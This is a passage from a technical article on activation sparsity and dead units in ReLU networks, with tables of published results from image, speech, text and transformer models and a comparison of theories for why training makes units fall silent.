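But the 50% figure is an average over units, or over random draws of the weights, and a particular unit with fixed weights may be active much more or less often. For a unit with two inputs that are never negative, such as pixel intensities, both weights have a one in four chance of being positive, which makes the unit active for every input except (0, 0). They have the same chance of both being negative, which makes the unit dead from the start. The average is still 50%, but only the remaining half of the units can distinguish between inputs by switching on and off.

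The problem is worse with a single input. In *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations*, Steinwart (2019) considers one input between 0 and 1, with zero biases and symmetric weights. Units with positive weights are always on and units with negative weights are always off, so half of the units are dead and the other half are linear over the whole range of the data. The network can then represent only a straight line. This is code B from the earlier example of two four-unit layers, with an exact sparsity of 50% and no useful information in the pattern of zeros.

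More inputs make it less likely that all of a unit's weights have the same sign, but a shared offset can still cause the problem. If all the input vectors lie close to a common mean m, the sign of w · m largely determines whether the unit is on, whichever one it receives. Rectified layers tend to create such offsets because their outputs are never negative.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, saw the effect in deep networks before training. At every depth, units were active on half of the inputs on average, but the researchers call this average "misleading". By layer 50 of an ordinary network, each unit was either always active or always inactive. They also measured how often a unit was active on both of two different inputs. This share would be a quarter if a unit's activity on one input were independent of its activity on the other. It rose with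 depth, as it must if units stop distinguishing between inputs, and it would reach one half if every unit were always active or always inactive. With batch normalization, which removes the offset, most units were active on about half of the inputs and the share stayed at a quarter.

Training can also change the starting figure of 50%, mainly through the biases. If a unit's pre-activations follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, a bias of −s raises the share of zeros from 50% to 84%, and a bias of +s lowers it to 16%. *How far can we go without convolution* (2015) notes that sparse units typically learn strongly negative biases. The symmetry argument gives no way to predict the biases after training.

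### Image results and the softplus comparison

To test the concern that hard zeros block the gradient, Glorot and colleagues compared the rectifier with softplus, whose slope is positive everywhere, and with tanh. They used four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR10 (colour photographs in ten classes), NISTP (distorted characters in 62 classes) and NORB (the cluttered toy images that Nair and Hinton had used). The networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units each, except on NORB, where they had two layers of 4,000 and 2,000 units to match Nair and Hinton's.

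The set-up multiplied the outputs of half the rectified units by −1, which cancels a layer's average output and so reduces the kind of offset described above. The loss also included an L1 penalty on the activations, with a coefficient of 0.001.

Without pre-training, the test errors were:

| Dataset | Rectifier | Tanh | Softplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.43% | 1.57% | 1.77% |
| CIFAR10 | 50.86% | 52.62% | 53.20% |
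| NISTP | 32.64% | 36.46% | 35.48% |
| NORB | 16.40% | 19.29% | 17.68% |

Without pre-training, the rectifier had the lowest error on all four datasets. It misclassified only 14 fewer test images than tanh out of 10,000 on MNIST, but 764 fewer out of 20,000 on NISTP. Pre-training narrowed the gaps on MNIST and CIFAR10, where softplus then had slightly lower error than the rectifier (1.17% against 1.20%, and 49.52% against 49.96%). The rectifier gained little from pre-training when all the training images had labels, but it gained a great deal when only a small share of the NORB images did.

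On NORB they also tested functions between softplus and the rectifier, using the formula

(1/α) · log(1 + e^(αz))

With α = 1 this is softplus, and as α grows the curve approaches max(0, z). The table gives the test error for each α, together with the function's output and slope at z = −1:

| α | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | ∞ (rectifier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 17.68% | 17.53% | 16.9% | 16.66% | 16.54% | 16.40% |
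| Output at z = −1 | 0.313 | 0.185 | 0.063 | 0.016 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| Slope at z = −1 | 0.269 | 0.214 | 0.119 | 0.047 | 0.002 | 0 |

The error falls at every step as the slope for negative inputs shrinks to zero, whereas it would be expected to rise if blocked gradients were harming training. Glorot and colleagues suggest that hard zeros may even help, because the training signal then goes only to the units that were active.

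The results are stronger evidence for the first conclusion than for the second. Exact zeros appear only in the last column, but by α = 3 the error has already fallen by 1.02 of the total 1.28 percentage points. Going from α = 6 to the rectifier changes the result by about 80 of 58,320 test images, a difference chance could explain. Most of the improvement comes from bending the curve more sharply and bringing its output for negative inputs close to zero.

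### How far the gradient argument reaches

The paper argues that zeros are harmless because gradients can still flow through the active units. This holds as long as each layer has some. In a new network with zero biases, the chance that all N units in a layer output zero for a given input is 2⁻ᴺ, and one such layer blocks every path through the network. With 50 layers of 5 units, this happens somewhere in the network for about 80% of inputs. With 10 units per layer it happens for about 5%, and with 1,000 it practically never happens. Rister and Rubin (2020), in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, prove more generally that deeper networks are less likely to start at a point from which they can learn, but that depth can grow indefinitely if width grows as well. The 2011 networks were not at risk because they were wide and had at most three hidden layers.

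Even when gradients can flow through the active units, zeros limit the data each weight learns from. *How far can we go without convolution* describes sparsity as a form of data scarcity. The weights into a unit change only on examples that activate it. If 83.4% of a layer's activations are zero, as in the MNIST networks, the average unit learns from about 8,300 of the 50,000 training images. A weight between two hidden units changes only when both are active, which would happen on about 1,400 images if they activated independently.

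The same paper reports an experiment with a narrow linear layer inserted between two ReLU layers. The extra layer doesn't let the network represent anything new, because a single layer of weights could replace both linear steps, but it lets each training example adjust more weights. On CIFAR-10 the modified network reached an accuracy of 56.84%, higher than any of the three plain ReLU networks. This suggests that blocked gradients reduce accuracy, although the linear layer also reduces the number of parameters, which might have helped by itself.

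A further difficulty appears only in deep networks. Balduzzi and colleagues studied whether the gradients for two different inputs point in similar directions. Suppose that half of the units in each layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. Then only half of the units that pass back the gradient for one input also do so for the other, and the correlation between the two gradients halves with every layer. After L layers it is 1/2ᴸ, which is 1/8 for three layers but less than one in 16 million for 24, when the gradients look like random noise. A step that improves the output for one input is then almost no guide to what would improve it for another. This happens when activity is spread evenly over the units, whereas permanently active units would make the gradients more alike. Connections that skip over layers greatly reduce the problem, and later deep networks rely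 on them.

### Measured sparsity and the L1 penalty

Glorot and colleagues measured the average exact sparsity of the hidden layers after training. It was 83.4% on MNIST, 73.8% on NORB, 72.0% on CIFAR10 and 68.0% on NISTP, all well above the 50% expected at the start of training. The paper presents these figures as evidence that rectifier networks are "truly deep sparse networks".

These networks had been trained with the L1 penalty, so the figures do not show how sparse a rectifier network becomes without it. "Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks" states that the penalty was added to increase sparsity and to stop the activations from growing without limit. Even with a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty can be large because it sums over many units. The MNIST networks had 3,000 hidden units, of which about 500 were active on an average image. If each of those had an output of 1, the penalty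 would add 0.5 to the loss. A network that guesses at random among ten digits has a loss of 2.3, and a well-trained one has a loss close to zero, so late in training the penalty could easily be the larger term.

One experiment in the paper could have answered the question. It trained 200 rectifier networks on MNIST, without pre-training, with penalties ranging from 0 to 0.01. Networks with 70% to almost 85% zeros had similar test errors, and sparser networks did worse. But the paper plots error against the sparsity each network reached and doesn't state how sparse the penalty-free networks were. They may well be the ones near 70%, since a stronger penalty should produce more zeros, but that is a guess. Even if it is right, MNIST had the highest sparsity of the paper's four datasets. Later measurements of ReLU layers in convolutional networks, such as those in *Speeding up Convolutional Neural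 Networks By Exploiting the Sparsity of Rectifier Units* (2017), range from about 50% to 95% zeros.

In the 200 networks, extra sparsity was harmless up to a point. The error stayed about the same as the share of zeros rose from 70% to 85%, but it should have fallen if sparsity itself improved generalization.

The averages also don't show how activity was spread across units. On an average MNIST image, about 166 of the 1,000 units in a layer were active. The paper doesn't report how often each unit was active, so these could be the same units every time or different ones for each image. The good test errors make a fixed set unlikely, but a mixture of fixed and varying units is quite possible. The best networks had 50 to 80% zeros, compared with an assumed 95 to 99% in the brain, and the paper cautiously concludes that this sparsity "may explain some of the benefit" of rectifiers.

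### Restaurant reviews

Text should have been the ideal case for the argument. Glorot and colleagues took reviews from the restaurant site OpenTable and trained networks to predict the number of stars, from one to five. The input listed which of the 5,000 most common words occurred in a review. On average only 0.6% of the entries were nonzero, or about 30 words. There were 10,000 labelled and 300,000 unlabelled reviews for training, and each hidden layer had 5,000 units. The networks were again pre-trained and again had an L1 penalty. The error is the root mean squared error in stars:

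| Network | Error | Exact sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 0.885 | 99.4% (the input itself) |
| Rectifier, one hidden layer | 0.807 | 28.9% |
| Rectifier, three hidden layers | 0.746 | 53.9% |
| Tanh, three hidden layers | 0.774 | 0% |

The deep rectifier network made the best predictions, by margins several times larger than the reported variation between runs. But the single hidden layer had only 28.9% zeros, far fewer than the 50% expected at random initialization. For an average review of about 30 listed words, more than 3,500 of its 5,000 units were active. Training had made the layer denser, despite the penalty and the extremely sparse input.

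The comparison with tanh is also weak evidence that sparsity helps. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* argues that sparse internal representations suit this task because the input is sparse and varies in length. The deep rectifier network was sparser than the deep tanh network and did better, but the two also differ in the shape of their activation function. The deep tanh network, which had no zeros at all, had a lower error than the rectifier network with one hidden layer, so depth mattered more here than exact zeros. On a second task, judging whether Amazon product reviews were positive or negative, the three-layer rectifier network was right 78.95% of the time, compared with 73.72% for the best earlier model. This result supports using rectifiers for text but doesn't explain why they work.

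### An early ReLU autoencoder

For pre-training, Glorot and colleagues needed an autoencoder with rectified hidden units. They defined its basic output as

f(x) = W_dec max(W_enc x + b_enc, 0) + b_dec

This is the same function as a modern ReLU sparse autoencoder, and the 2011 version also had an L1 penalty on the hidden activations.

The 2011 autoencoder differed from an interpretability dictionary in purpose and proportions. It was a denoising autoencoder, which received a damaged input (a quarter of the pixels set to zero, in the image experiments) and had to reconstruct the original. It supplied starting weights for a classifier, and its hidden units were not meant to be interpreted. Its first layer had 1,000 units for 784 pixels on MNIST and 1,000 units for 3,072 input values on CIFAR10, whereas an interpretability dictionary usually has many more latents than inputs.

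"Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks" compares four ways of turning f(x) into a reconstruction: leaving it unchanged, or passing it through a softplus, a sigmoid or another rectifier. Softplus worked best for images and the sigmoid for text. Today's SAEs generally use the linear output, because the activations they reconstruct can be negative and have no fixed upper limit.

A rectifier in the output layer can get stuck at 0 when the correct value is positive. Suppose the correct value of a pixel is 0.8 and the output unit's pre-activation is −0.5. The unit outputs 0, and because its slope is also 0, the error produces no correction. With softplus, the output would be 0.47 and the slope 0.38, so training could push the value up. "Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks" suggests in a footnote that hidden rectifiers avoid this problem because gradients can still flow through the other hidden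 units that are active. An output unit has no such substitute, since it alone produces its pixel. This explains how a layer can keep learning while some of its units output 0, but a hidden unit that outputs 0 on every example still receives no gradient.

### Two units for a signed quantity

The paper mentions one more cost of rectifiers. A quantity such as "brighter on the left than on the right" can be positive or negative, and a single tanh unit can represent both directions. A rectifier can represent only one. Two rectified units with opposite weights are needed to recover the signed value:

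z = max(0, z) − max(0, −z)

Glorot and colleagues note that a rectifier network may need twice as many hidden units as a tanh network to represent symmetric or antisymmetric behaviour efficiently. They compared rectifier and tanh networks with the same number of units, which makes the rectifier networks' lower errors more impressive.

The pairs also make sparsity harder to interpret. Whenever z is not zero, exactly one unit of the pair is on. If the underlying quantities are never zero, a layer made up entirely of such pairs is exactly 50% sparse on every input. But the zeros only indicate signs, so the layer's code is as dense as that of half as many linear units.

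Later designers built the pairing into the activation function. Fleuret's lecture slides *Rectifiers* describe the concatenated ReLU of Shang and colleagues (2016), which replaces each z with the two numbers max(0, z) and max(0, −z). This doubles the number of activations but preserves their overall size, since the squares of the two add up to z². According to the review *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), networks with this function performed better with fewer parameters because the function removed redundancy. Ordinary ReLU networks had apparently been using separate weights for opposite versions of the same filter. Similar pairs of opposite latents appear in sparse autoencoders.

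## Sparsity in networks trained without a sparsity penalty

Glorot and colleagues used a penalty on the activations, but other researchers have measured rectifier networks trained without one. In most of these networks, training reduced the share of active units well below the 50% expected by symmetry at random initialization, and in some transformers it fell to a few percent. There are clear exceptions, and researchers disagree about what causes the sparsity.

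### Speech recognition networks

Maas and colleagues trained networks to recognise speech sounds in 300 hours of telephone conversations. They used no pre-training and no regularization (measures against overfitting), so neither an L1 penalty nor weight decay can explain the zero activations they found. They fed 10,000 held-out inputs to their largest networks, which had four hidden layers of 2,048 units each, and recorded how often each unit in the last hidden layer was active.

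The ReLUs had an average activation frequency of 0.11, so their outputs were exactly zero 89% of the time. The average for tanh units was more than six times as high, but that comparison depends on the cut-off for counting a tanh unit as off. The drop from 50% to 11% doesn't depend on a cut-off, so it is better evidence that training made the ReLU layer sparse.

Activity was also spread over many units. The standard deviation of the activation frequencies was 0.04. It would have been 0.31 if 11% of the units had been always on and the rest dead. With a standard deviation of 0.04, at most about one unit in eight could have been dead. Maas and colleagues take the tanh layer's higher standard deviation, 0.14, as a sign that the ReLU code was more evenly spread. Relative to the average, however, the ReLU frequencies varied more (by about a third, compared with about a fifth for tanh), because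 the tanh average was much higher.

In the same paper, leaky ReLUs with a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs had pre-activations above zero about as rarely as ordinary ReLUs. If the zeros came mainly from units that got stuck below zero, the leaky units should have been active more often, because their gradients let them recover. This test is weak, though, because the gradient through an inactive leaky unit is a hundredth of its normal size.

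### Convolutional networks

In *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, Douglas and Yu (2018) tracked activation frequencies in each layer of four convolutional networks as they learned to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. VGG-9 and VGG-16 were ordinary networks, while ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 had skip connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer. All four had weight decay but no penalty on activations, and the results are averages over ten training runs.

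After training, layers without skip connections generally had an average activation frequency below 0.5. The frequency tended to fall from the input to the output, except in VGG-16, where it was lowest near the middle, at about 0.2 in the eighth layer. Layers with skip connections were more active. In a standard ResNet, the skip connection carries the output of an earlier ReLU, which is never negative, so adding it can only raise the pre-activations.

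These networks also used batch normalization, which replaces any offset from the layer below with a learned shift. If a unit's pre-activations are normally distributed, an activation frequency of 0.2 requires a shift of about −0.8 standard deviations. The low frequencies in the VGG networks therefore come from shifts that the networks learned during training. Douglas and Yu report only layer averages, which don't show whether activity was spread evenly across the units in a layer.

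### Transformers

The lowest percentages come from transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer represents each token as a vector and alternates between attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and small two-layer networks called MLPs, which process each token separately. In T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, each MLP expands a vector of 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden units, applies a ReLU and reduces the result back to 768 numbers.

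Li, You and colleagues (2022) found in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* that about 50% of T5's hidden units were active on a given token before training. After training, the average across layers was 2.7%, or about 83 units per token, with a range from 1.1% in the sparsest layer to 12.0% in the densest. The average was 6.3% in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and the language model BERT stayed below 10%. T5's figures were almost the same on new text as on the training data.

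Both models were trained with some regularization. T5 had dropout, which randomly switches off units, and the vision transformer had weight decay. Weight decay doesn't create zeros directly, because shrinking a unit's weights and bias by the same factor leaves the sign of its pre-activation unchanged. Dropout, however, adds noise, which is one proposed cause of sparsity.

Li and colleagues also measured how much sparsity an L1 penalty adds. Without it, 5.67% of the activations in their vision transformer were nonzero, and the model classified 74.85% of test images correctly. A penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 reduced the nonzero share to 4.52% with almost the same accuracy, 74.98%. With a coefficient of 1, the share fell to 1.60% and accuracy to 73.21%. Most of the sparsity was therefore present without the penalty.

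To find out whether the sparsity came from the data, they changed the training data of the vision transformer in three ways:

| Possible source of sparsity | Change to the data | Active units after training |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful labels | Random labels | Below 10% in every layer |
| Structure in natural images | Random pixels | Below 10% in every layer |
| More capacity than the data require | New random images and labels at every step | About 10–20% in the middle layers, fewer in the first four |

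All three changes affected the percentages, but none brought them back to 50%. Li and colleagues conclude that sparsity probably comes from the training process. However, the last test also made inactivity less harmful to performance. If the labels are random and no image appears twice, the best strategy is to give the same answer every time, which requires no input-dependent activity. In a similar test on small two-layer networks, almost all the units became inactive and accuracy stayed at chance.

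Larger models were sparser in percentage terms. In a T5 with 32 layers, many of the middle layers had less than 1% of their units active. Wider layers had a lower percentage of active units but more active units per token.

Not all networks are this sparse. Li and colleagues found more than 10% of units active in every layer of their ResNets. In MLP-Mixer, an all-MLP image network, more than 50% were active in the layers that combine information across positions, which the researchers attribute to the layers' small width of 384 units. For *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (2023), Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues trained small versions of the language model GPT-2 with three MLP layers. Without added noise, 17%, 18% and 30% of the units in these layers were active. In a simple image classifier, the figure was 66%, higher than at initialization. The 2011 restaurant network also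 became denser during training.

### The same average with different patterns of use

Li and colleagues checked whether a few units accounted for all the activation in T5. In the first layer, about 93.5% of the units were active on less than 10% of tokens, and a few were active on around half. No unit was dead in a sample of 409,600 tokens, although the least active one fired on about 0.001% of them, or roughly four.

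Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, found a much less even pattern in a six-layer language model with 32,768 hidden units per MLP. They counted the units active on an average token and the units active at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the average activation frequency of the units in use:

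| Layer | Used in the first training batch | Used in a batch after training | Active per token after training | Average frequency of units in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 13.3% | 4.1% | 31% |
| 2 | 93.2% | 79.3% | 6.8% | 9% |
| 3 | 90.9% | 71.0% | 7.1% | 10% |
| 4 | 89.0% | 73.0% | 6.4% | 9% |
| 5 | 88.2% | 86.1% | 2.6% | 3% |
| 6 | 87.5% | 95.6% | 3.0% | 3% |

The first and last layers are about equally sparse per token, but the last layer uses nearly all its units, each of them rarely, while the first uses only about an eighth of its units, many of them often. Of the first-layer units that fired at all in a sequence of 512 tokens, the most active tenth were on for at least 94.6% of the tokens. These units account for more than a quarter of the layer's activity. The first layer is therefore closer to code B, with its dense and dead units, than its average sparsity suggests.

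The table also separates the effects of initialization and training. Before training, between 3% and 12.5% of the units in each layer were silent for every example in the first batch, and the share rose with depth. The weights were drawn in the same way for every layer, so the rise must have come from the random layers below shifting the inputs. Training reversed the order, leaving the first layer with the fewest units in use and the last with the most.

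It is unclear why the first layer differs so much from T5's. Wild and Anderson's layers are more than ten times as wide, and some of their unused units may be active too rarely to show up in one batch. A unit that fires on 0.001% of tokens has an 8% chance of firing at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens. The learning rate also matters, but the relationship is not simple. The first layer used 37.4% of its units with a third of the usual peak rate, and 19.9% with a rate higher than usual.

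### Language models without exact zeros

Many language models use smoother functions than the ReLU. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and SiLU multiplies z by its sigmoid. SwiGLU layers multiply a SiLU output by a second weighted sum of the inputs. For negative z, GELU and SiLU give small negative numbers that approach zero without reaching it. At z = −3, GELU outputs about −0.004 and SiLU about −0.14. As with tanh, any sparsity figure depends on how close to zero an output must be to count as inactive.

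The pre-activations can still show whether the same process is occurring. Li and colleagues trained BERT with GELU and found that the pre-activations moved towards negative values during training, much as they did with ReLU. Replacing GELU with ReLU in their vision transformer lowered accuracy on a large image dataset only slightly, from 47.78% to 47.58%.

Researchers can also restore the ReLU after training. Wild and Anderson describe *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023), in which Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced GELU or SiLU with ReLU in trained language models and fine-tuned them briefly. The models lost little performance, and many of their activations were then exactly zero. Wild and Anderson take this as a sign of "latent sparsity" in the original models. The fine-tuning might have created some of this sparsity, so a stronger test would count the negative pre-activations before the switch to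 ReLU.

Exact zeros are useful in practice because a program can skip any multiplication by zero and so run faster. So far the savings have been much smaller than the percentage of zeros would allow. When Li and colleagues kept only the 128 largest activations per layer in an 11-billion-parameter T5, generating text one token at a time became about 10% faster. The gain is small because the active units change from token to token and the chips in use are designed for dense calculations.

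### Gradients at the start of training

Li and colleagues' own explanation concerns the first training step. Suppose that a layer of ReLUs feeds directly into the network's output, and that unit i adds its activation aᵢ times a vector of outgoing weights vᵢ. With half the squared error as the loss and y as the correct output, the derivative for an active unit's pre-activation is

∂L/∂zᵢ = aᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ(vⱼ · vᵢ) − vᵢ · y

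Before training, the outgoing weights are random with an average of zero and do not depend on y. The second and third terms therefore average to zero, but the first is always positive. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so on average it lowers the pre-activation of every active unit. An untrained unit adds random noise to the output, so reducing its activation reduces the error. Li and colleagues prove the same result for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

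The proof covers only the last hidden layer at the first training step, because the outgoing weights depend on the labels after that. The push toward smaller activations also weakens as aᵢ approaches zero. This push explains why activations shrink, but not why most pre-activations end up well below zero. A possible explanation is that a unit uses the same weights and bias for every input, so lowering its bias to reduce a strong activation on one input also turns it off on others.

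In Wild and Anderson's measurements, the number of active units per token fell first in the last layer, then in the one below it, and so on towards the input. This fits the idea that the push towards sparsity starts at the output. But the decline in T5 continued over many training steps, which the proof doesn't cover.

### Noise and large steps

Bricken and colleagues propose that units turn off to block noise. Suppose noise in the input shifts a unit's pre-activation by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. If the pre-activation without noise is 2, the mean squared change in the unit's output is 0.96. The figure is 0.5 at a pre-activation of 0 and 0.006 at −2. A network trained on noisy inputs can therefore reduce its errors by keeping each unit well below zero most of the time and well above zero when it is needed. It also helps if each unit responds to a distinctive feature,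 because units with similar weights pass on the same noise.

In autoencoders trained to reconstruct clean images from noisy ones, more noise led to more negative biases and fewer active units. The effect persisted after the noise was removed. In the small GPT-2 models, training with strong noise and then removing it reduced the shares of active units from 17%, 18% and 30% to 6%, 2% and 13%, respectively, without a significant loss of performance. In some of the other deep networks, however, the extra zero activations came from dead units.

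The experiments show that noise can cause sparsity, but not that it does so in ordinary training, because Bricken and colleagues added the noise themselves. Maas and colleagues added no noise and still found only 11% of units active, although the telephone recordings they used already contained some.

Ordinary training also gets noise from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples rather than the whole dataset. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) argue in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* that large steps keep this noise strong. The weights jump between the sides of a valley in the loss, the loss stops falling, and the noise persists because it grows with the step size and the remaining loss. A ReLU that fires on fewer examples is less exposed to this noise, since its incoming weights change only when it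 is active. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that the noise drives networks towards states where ReLUs fire on fewer examples. Their supporting theory covers only a very simple linear model with two weights per input.

They tested the idea on DenseNets, a type of convolutional network, without weight decay or other explicit regularization. Near the output, 50–60% of features were active after training with small step sizes and 10–20% with large ones. The researchers counted units with highly correlated activations as one, so these figures don't measure sparsity exactly, and some of the reduction may come from units becoming more alike.

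Two other results suggest that step size affects sparsity. In Li and colleagues' two-layer networks, higher learning rates led to fewer active units. Bricken and colleagues found that even with noise added to the data, about half of the units could stay active when the network was trained using plain SGD with a low learning rate and large batches. In that case, noise alone was not enough to reduce the number of active units.

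### Flat minima

A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights hardly increase the loss. SGD tends to end up in flat minima because its noise moves the weights out of narrow ones. *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) connects flatness with sparsity through robustness to small changes in weights and hidden activations. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive an exact equation for deep networks in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*.

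The equation follows from the gradient for a unit's incoming weights, which is (∂L/∂a) · x for a layer input x if the unit is active and zero otherwise. Adding up the squared sizes of these gradients over the layer and averaging over examples gives

average number of active units = G / g

Here G is the average squared gradient for all the layer's incoming weights, and g is the average squared gradient for one active unit's weights. With cross-entropy loss, G also equals a sum of curvature terms that Peng and colleagues call augmented flatness. Despite the name, a lower value means a flatter minimum.

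Because the equation holds for dense networks too, it can't explain by itself why training makes networks sparse. Suppose G is 100 and g is 2, so that 50 units are active. If G rises to 150 and g to 15, only 10 units are active, even though the curvature is worse. In the vision transformers that Peng and colleagues measured, G also increased during training, especially at the beginning, but g increased faster, so the networks became sparser while becoming less flat by this measure. An explanation of the sparsity therefore has to account for the growth of g, which flatness doesn't do.

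The equation is still useful for designing sparser networks. Peng and colleagues made three changes intended to lower G or raise g, such as setting a minimum scale for the inputs to each MLP. Together, these changes improved sparsity during inference by at least 36% in relative terms.

### Telling the explanations apart

The four explanations make different assumptions, so different findings would count against them:

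| Explanation | Network covered by the theory | Training covered by the theory | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early gradients | The last hidden layer | The first step | Activity stays near 50% early on and falls only later |
| Noise in the data | One hidden layer | Noise added to every input | Clean inputs lead to equally sparse networks |
| Large steps | A two-layer linear model | SGD with large steps | Small steps lead to equally sparse networks |
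| Flat minima | Deep networks with ReLU MLPs | Any step, with cross-entropy loss | Equally flat minima are often dense |

Full-batch gradient descent uses the whole dataset at every step, so it can separate the effect of step size from that of gradient noise. In their simple linear model, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that large full-batch steps generally did not lead to the sparsest solution, which suggests that large steps must be combined with the noise of random batches. They also cite evidence that full-batch training with large steps can find flat minima that generalize poorly. Measuring the activations of deep ReLU networks trained this way would test whether flatness is enough to produce sparsity.

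Changing the activation function is another way to separate the explanations. A sigmoid is flat at both ends, so a unit could block noise by being either fully on or fully off. Its output is always positive, though, so the early gradients should push it towards off. When Li and colleagues trained BERT with sigmoid units, the pre-activations in the first layer became mostly negative, as with ReLU, which fits the early-gradient explanation. But Bricken and colleagues found no such sparsity in sigmoid networks trained with noise.

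Peng and colleagues designed activation functions with a flat stretch where the output is 1.6 or −1.6 instead of 0. In most of the deeper MLPs of a vision transformer, at least 70% of the pre-activations ended up on that stretch. This is hard to explain if training mainly pushes activations towards zero, but it fits a tendency to settle in regions where small changes have no effect. The networks also included a modification meant to strengthen gradient noise, so the tendency may be weaker in ordinary training.

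## How a hidden unit dies

The fall in pre-activations that makes many ReLU layers sparse can also leave a unit dead. A single large training step or a long run of small ones can cause this. Some units are dead before training begins.

### The gradient of a silent unit

For a unit with pre-activation z = w · x + b and output h = max(0, z), write δ for the derivative of the loss with respect to h, and 1[z > 0] for the ReLU's slope, which is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Averaged over n examples, the gradients are

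∂L/∂wⱼ = (1/n) Σ δ · 1[z > 0] · xⱼ

∂L/∂b = (1/n) Σ δ · 1[z > 0]

Every term contains the factor 1[z > 0]. If z is never positive, both sums are zero, however large the errors are. The unit's outgoing weights stop changing too, because their gradients are proportional to h, which is also zero.

How much this matters depends on where the unit is silent:

- Silence on one batch is normal. A unit that is active on 1% of examples is silent on about 28% of batches of 128, and later batches will still update it.
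- Silence on the whole training set stops all updates from the loss, unless the unit's inputs change.
- Silence on every possible input is permanent as long as the unit's own weights and bias stay the same.

Researchers use different sets of inputs to decide whether a unit is dead. Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, call a unit dead if it is inactive on the whole training set, although they found that 512 training examples gave nearly the same count of dead units. Shin and Karniadakis (2019), in *Trainability of ReLU networks and Data-dependent Initialization*, require a unit to be inactive on all inputs within a distance r of the origin, whether or not the data include them. For a unit with weights w and bias b, the highest pre-activation in that region is r‖w‖ + b, so the unit is dead there exactly when b ≤ −r‖w‖.

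### Death in a single step

Consider a unit with one input, h = max(0, wx + b), where w = 0.5, b = 0.1 and x lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that training uses the example x = 1, where h = 0.6, and that the derivative of the loss with respect to h is 2. The gradients for w and b are then both 2, and the result depends on the step size:

| Step size | New w | New b | z at x = 0 | z at x = 1 | Result |
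|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Active for every x above 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | Dead |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −1.4 | Dead |

Any step of 0.15 or more kills the unit. The gradient was correctly directed toward a smaller h on this example, but a step that large makes the unit output zero on every example.

This happens easily when the inputs come from other ReLUs. A step of size η on example x changes the pre-activation on another example x′ by

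−ηδ(x · x′ + 1)

Rectified inputs are never negative, so neither is x · x′. A step that lowers the pre-activation on one example therefore lowers it on all examples. The drop grows with the number and size of the active inputs. If 100 inputs equal 1 on both examples, the drop is 101ηδ. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) points out that most optimizers use the same learning rate for every parameter, which may be too high for some units. *Synaptic Stripping* (2023) suggests that large updates are perhaps the most common cause of death. It adds that when the learning rate starts high and then falls, units die early and stay dead.

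Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, calculates exactly how large a step is too large in a very small model. It has one weight w into a ReLU and one outgoing weight v, with the loss ½(v · max(0, w) − 1)². If w and v start at the same positive value, they stay equal while the unit is active, and a step of size a gives

w ← (1 + a)w − aw³

The loss is lowest at w = 1. If w starts below √(1 + 1/a), the unit never dies at step sizes a up to √27/2 − 1, or about 1.598. At larger step sizes, it can die. With a step size of 1.5, w goes from 0.73 to 1.24 and then 0.23, and it stays positive after that. With a step size of 1.7, w goes from 0.73 to 1.31 and then −0.28, where it stays.

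In this model, w can settle at 1 only if a is below 1, so a step size that allows training to converge does not kill the unit. Hofmann notes that random noise in the target can still kill it below the threshold, though rarely.

### Death through noise

Noise from random batches can gradually kill a unit because it moves the unit's weights only while the unit is active. If the weights cross into the region where the unit is inactive, they stop moving. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues compare this to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary gatekeeper that lets molecules through in only one direction.

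They model it as a random walk that starts at a distance w₀ from the boundary and ends when it gets there. After t steps with learning rate η, the probability that the unit is still active is

erf(w₀ / √(2ηt))

where erf is the error function of statistics. With w₀ = 1 and η = 0.01, this is 68% after 100 steps and 8% after 10,000, and it eventually falls to zero. Real training is less deadly, because the gradients shrink along with the loss. In the networks that Dufort-Labbé and colleagues trained, the number of dead units rose sharply at first and then levelled off.

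They also tested the one-way argument on a small network and 10,000 images of handwritten digits. In one version, they subtracted the full gradient from each batch's gradient and trained on the remaining noise alone. Units died about as often as in ordinary training. In another version, they applied Gaussian noise to all the weights, including those of dead units, and far fewer dead units accumulated because the noise revived some of them. This is good evidence that the one-way effect, rather than noise in general, is responsible. In a larger image network, ResNet-18, a higher learning rate and smaller batches each led to more deaths.

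Random labels are an extreme case because they leave a network nothing to learn. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes how the biases of a network trained on such labels drift downwards until its hidden units fire on almost no inputs. For networks without biases, it proves that a high learning rate kills every hidden unit, while with a low one the units survive but the network's output falls to roughly zero.

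### When a dead unit can revive

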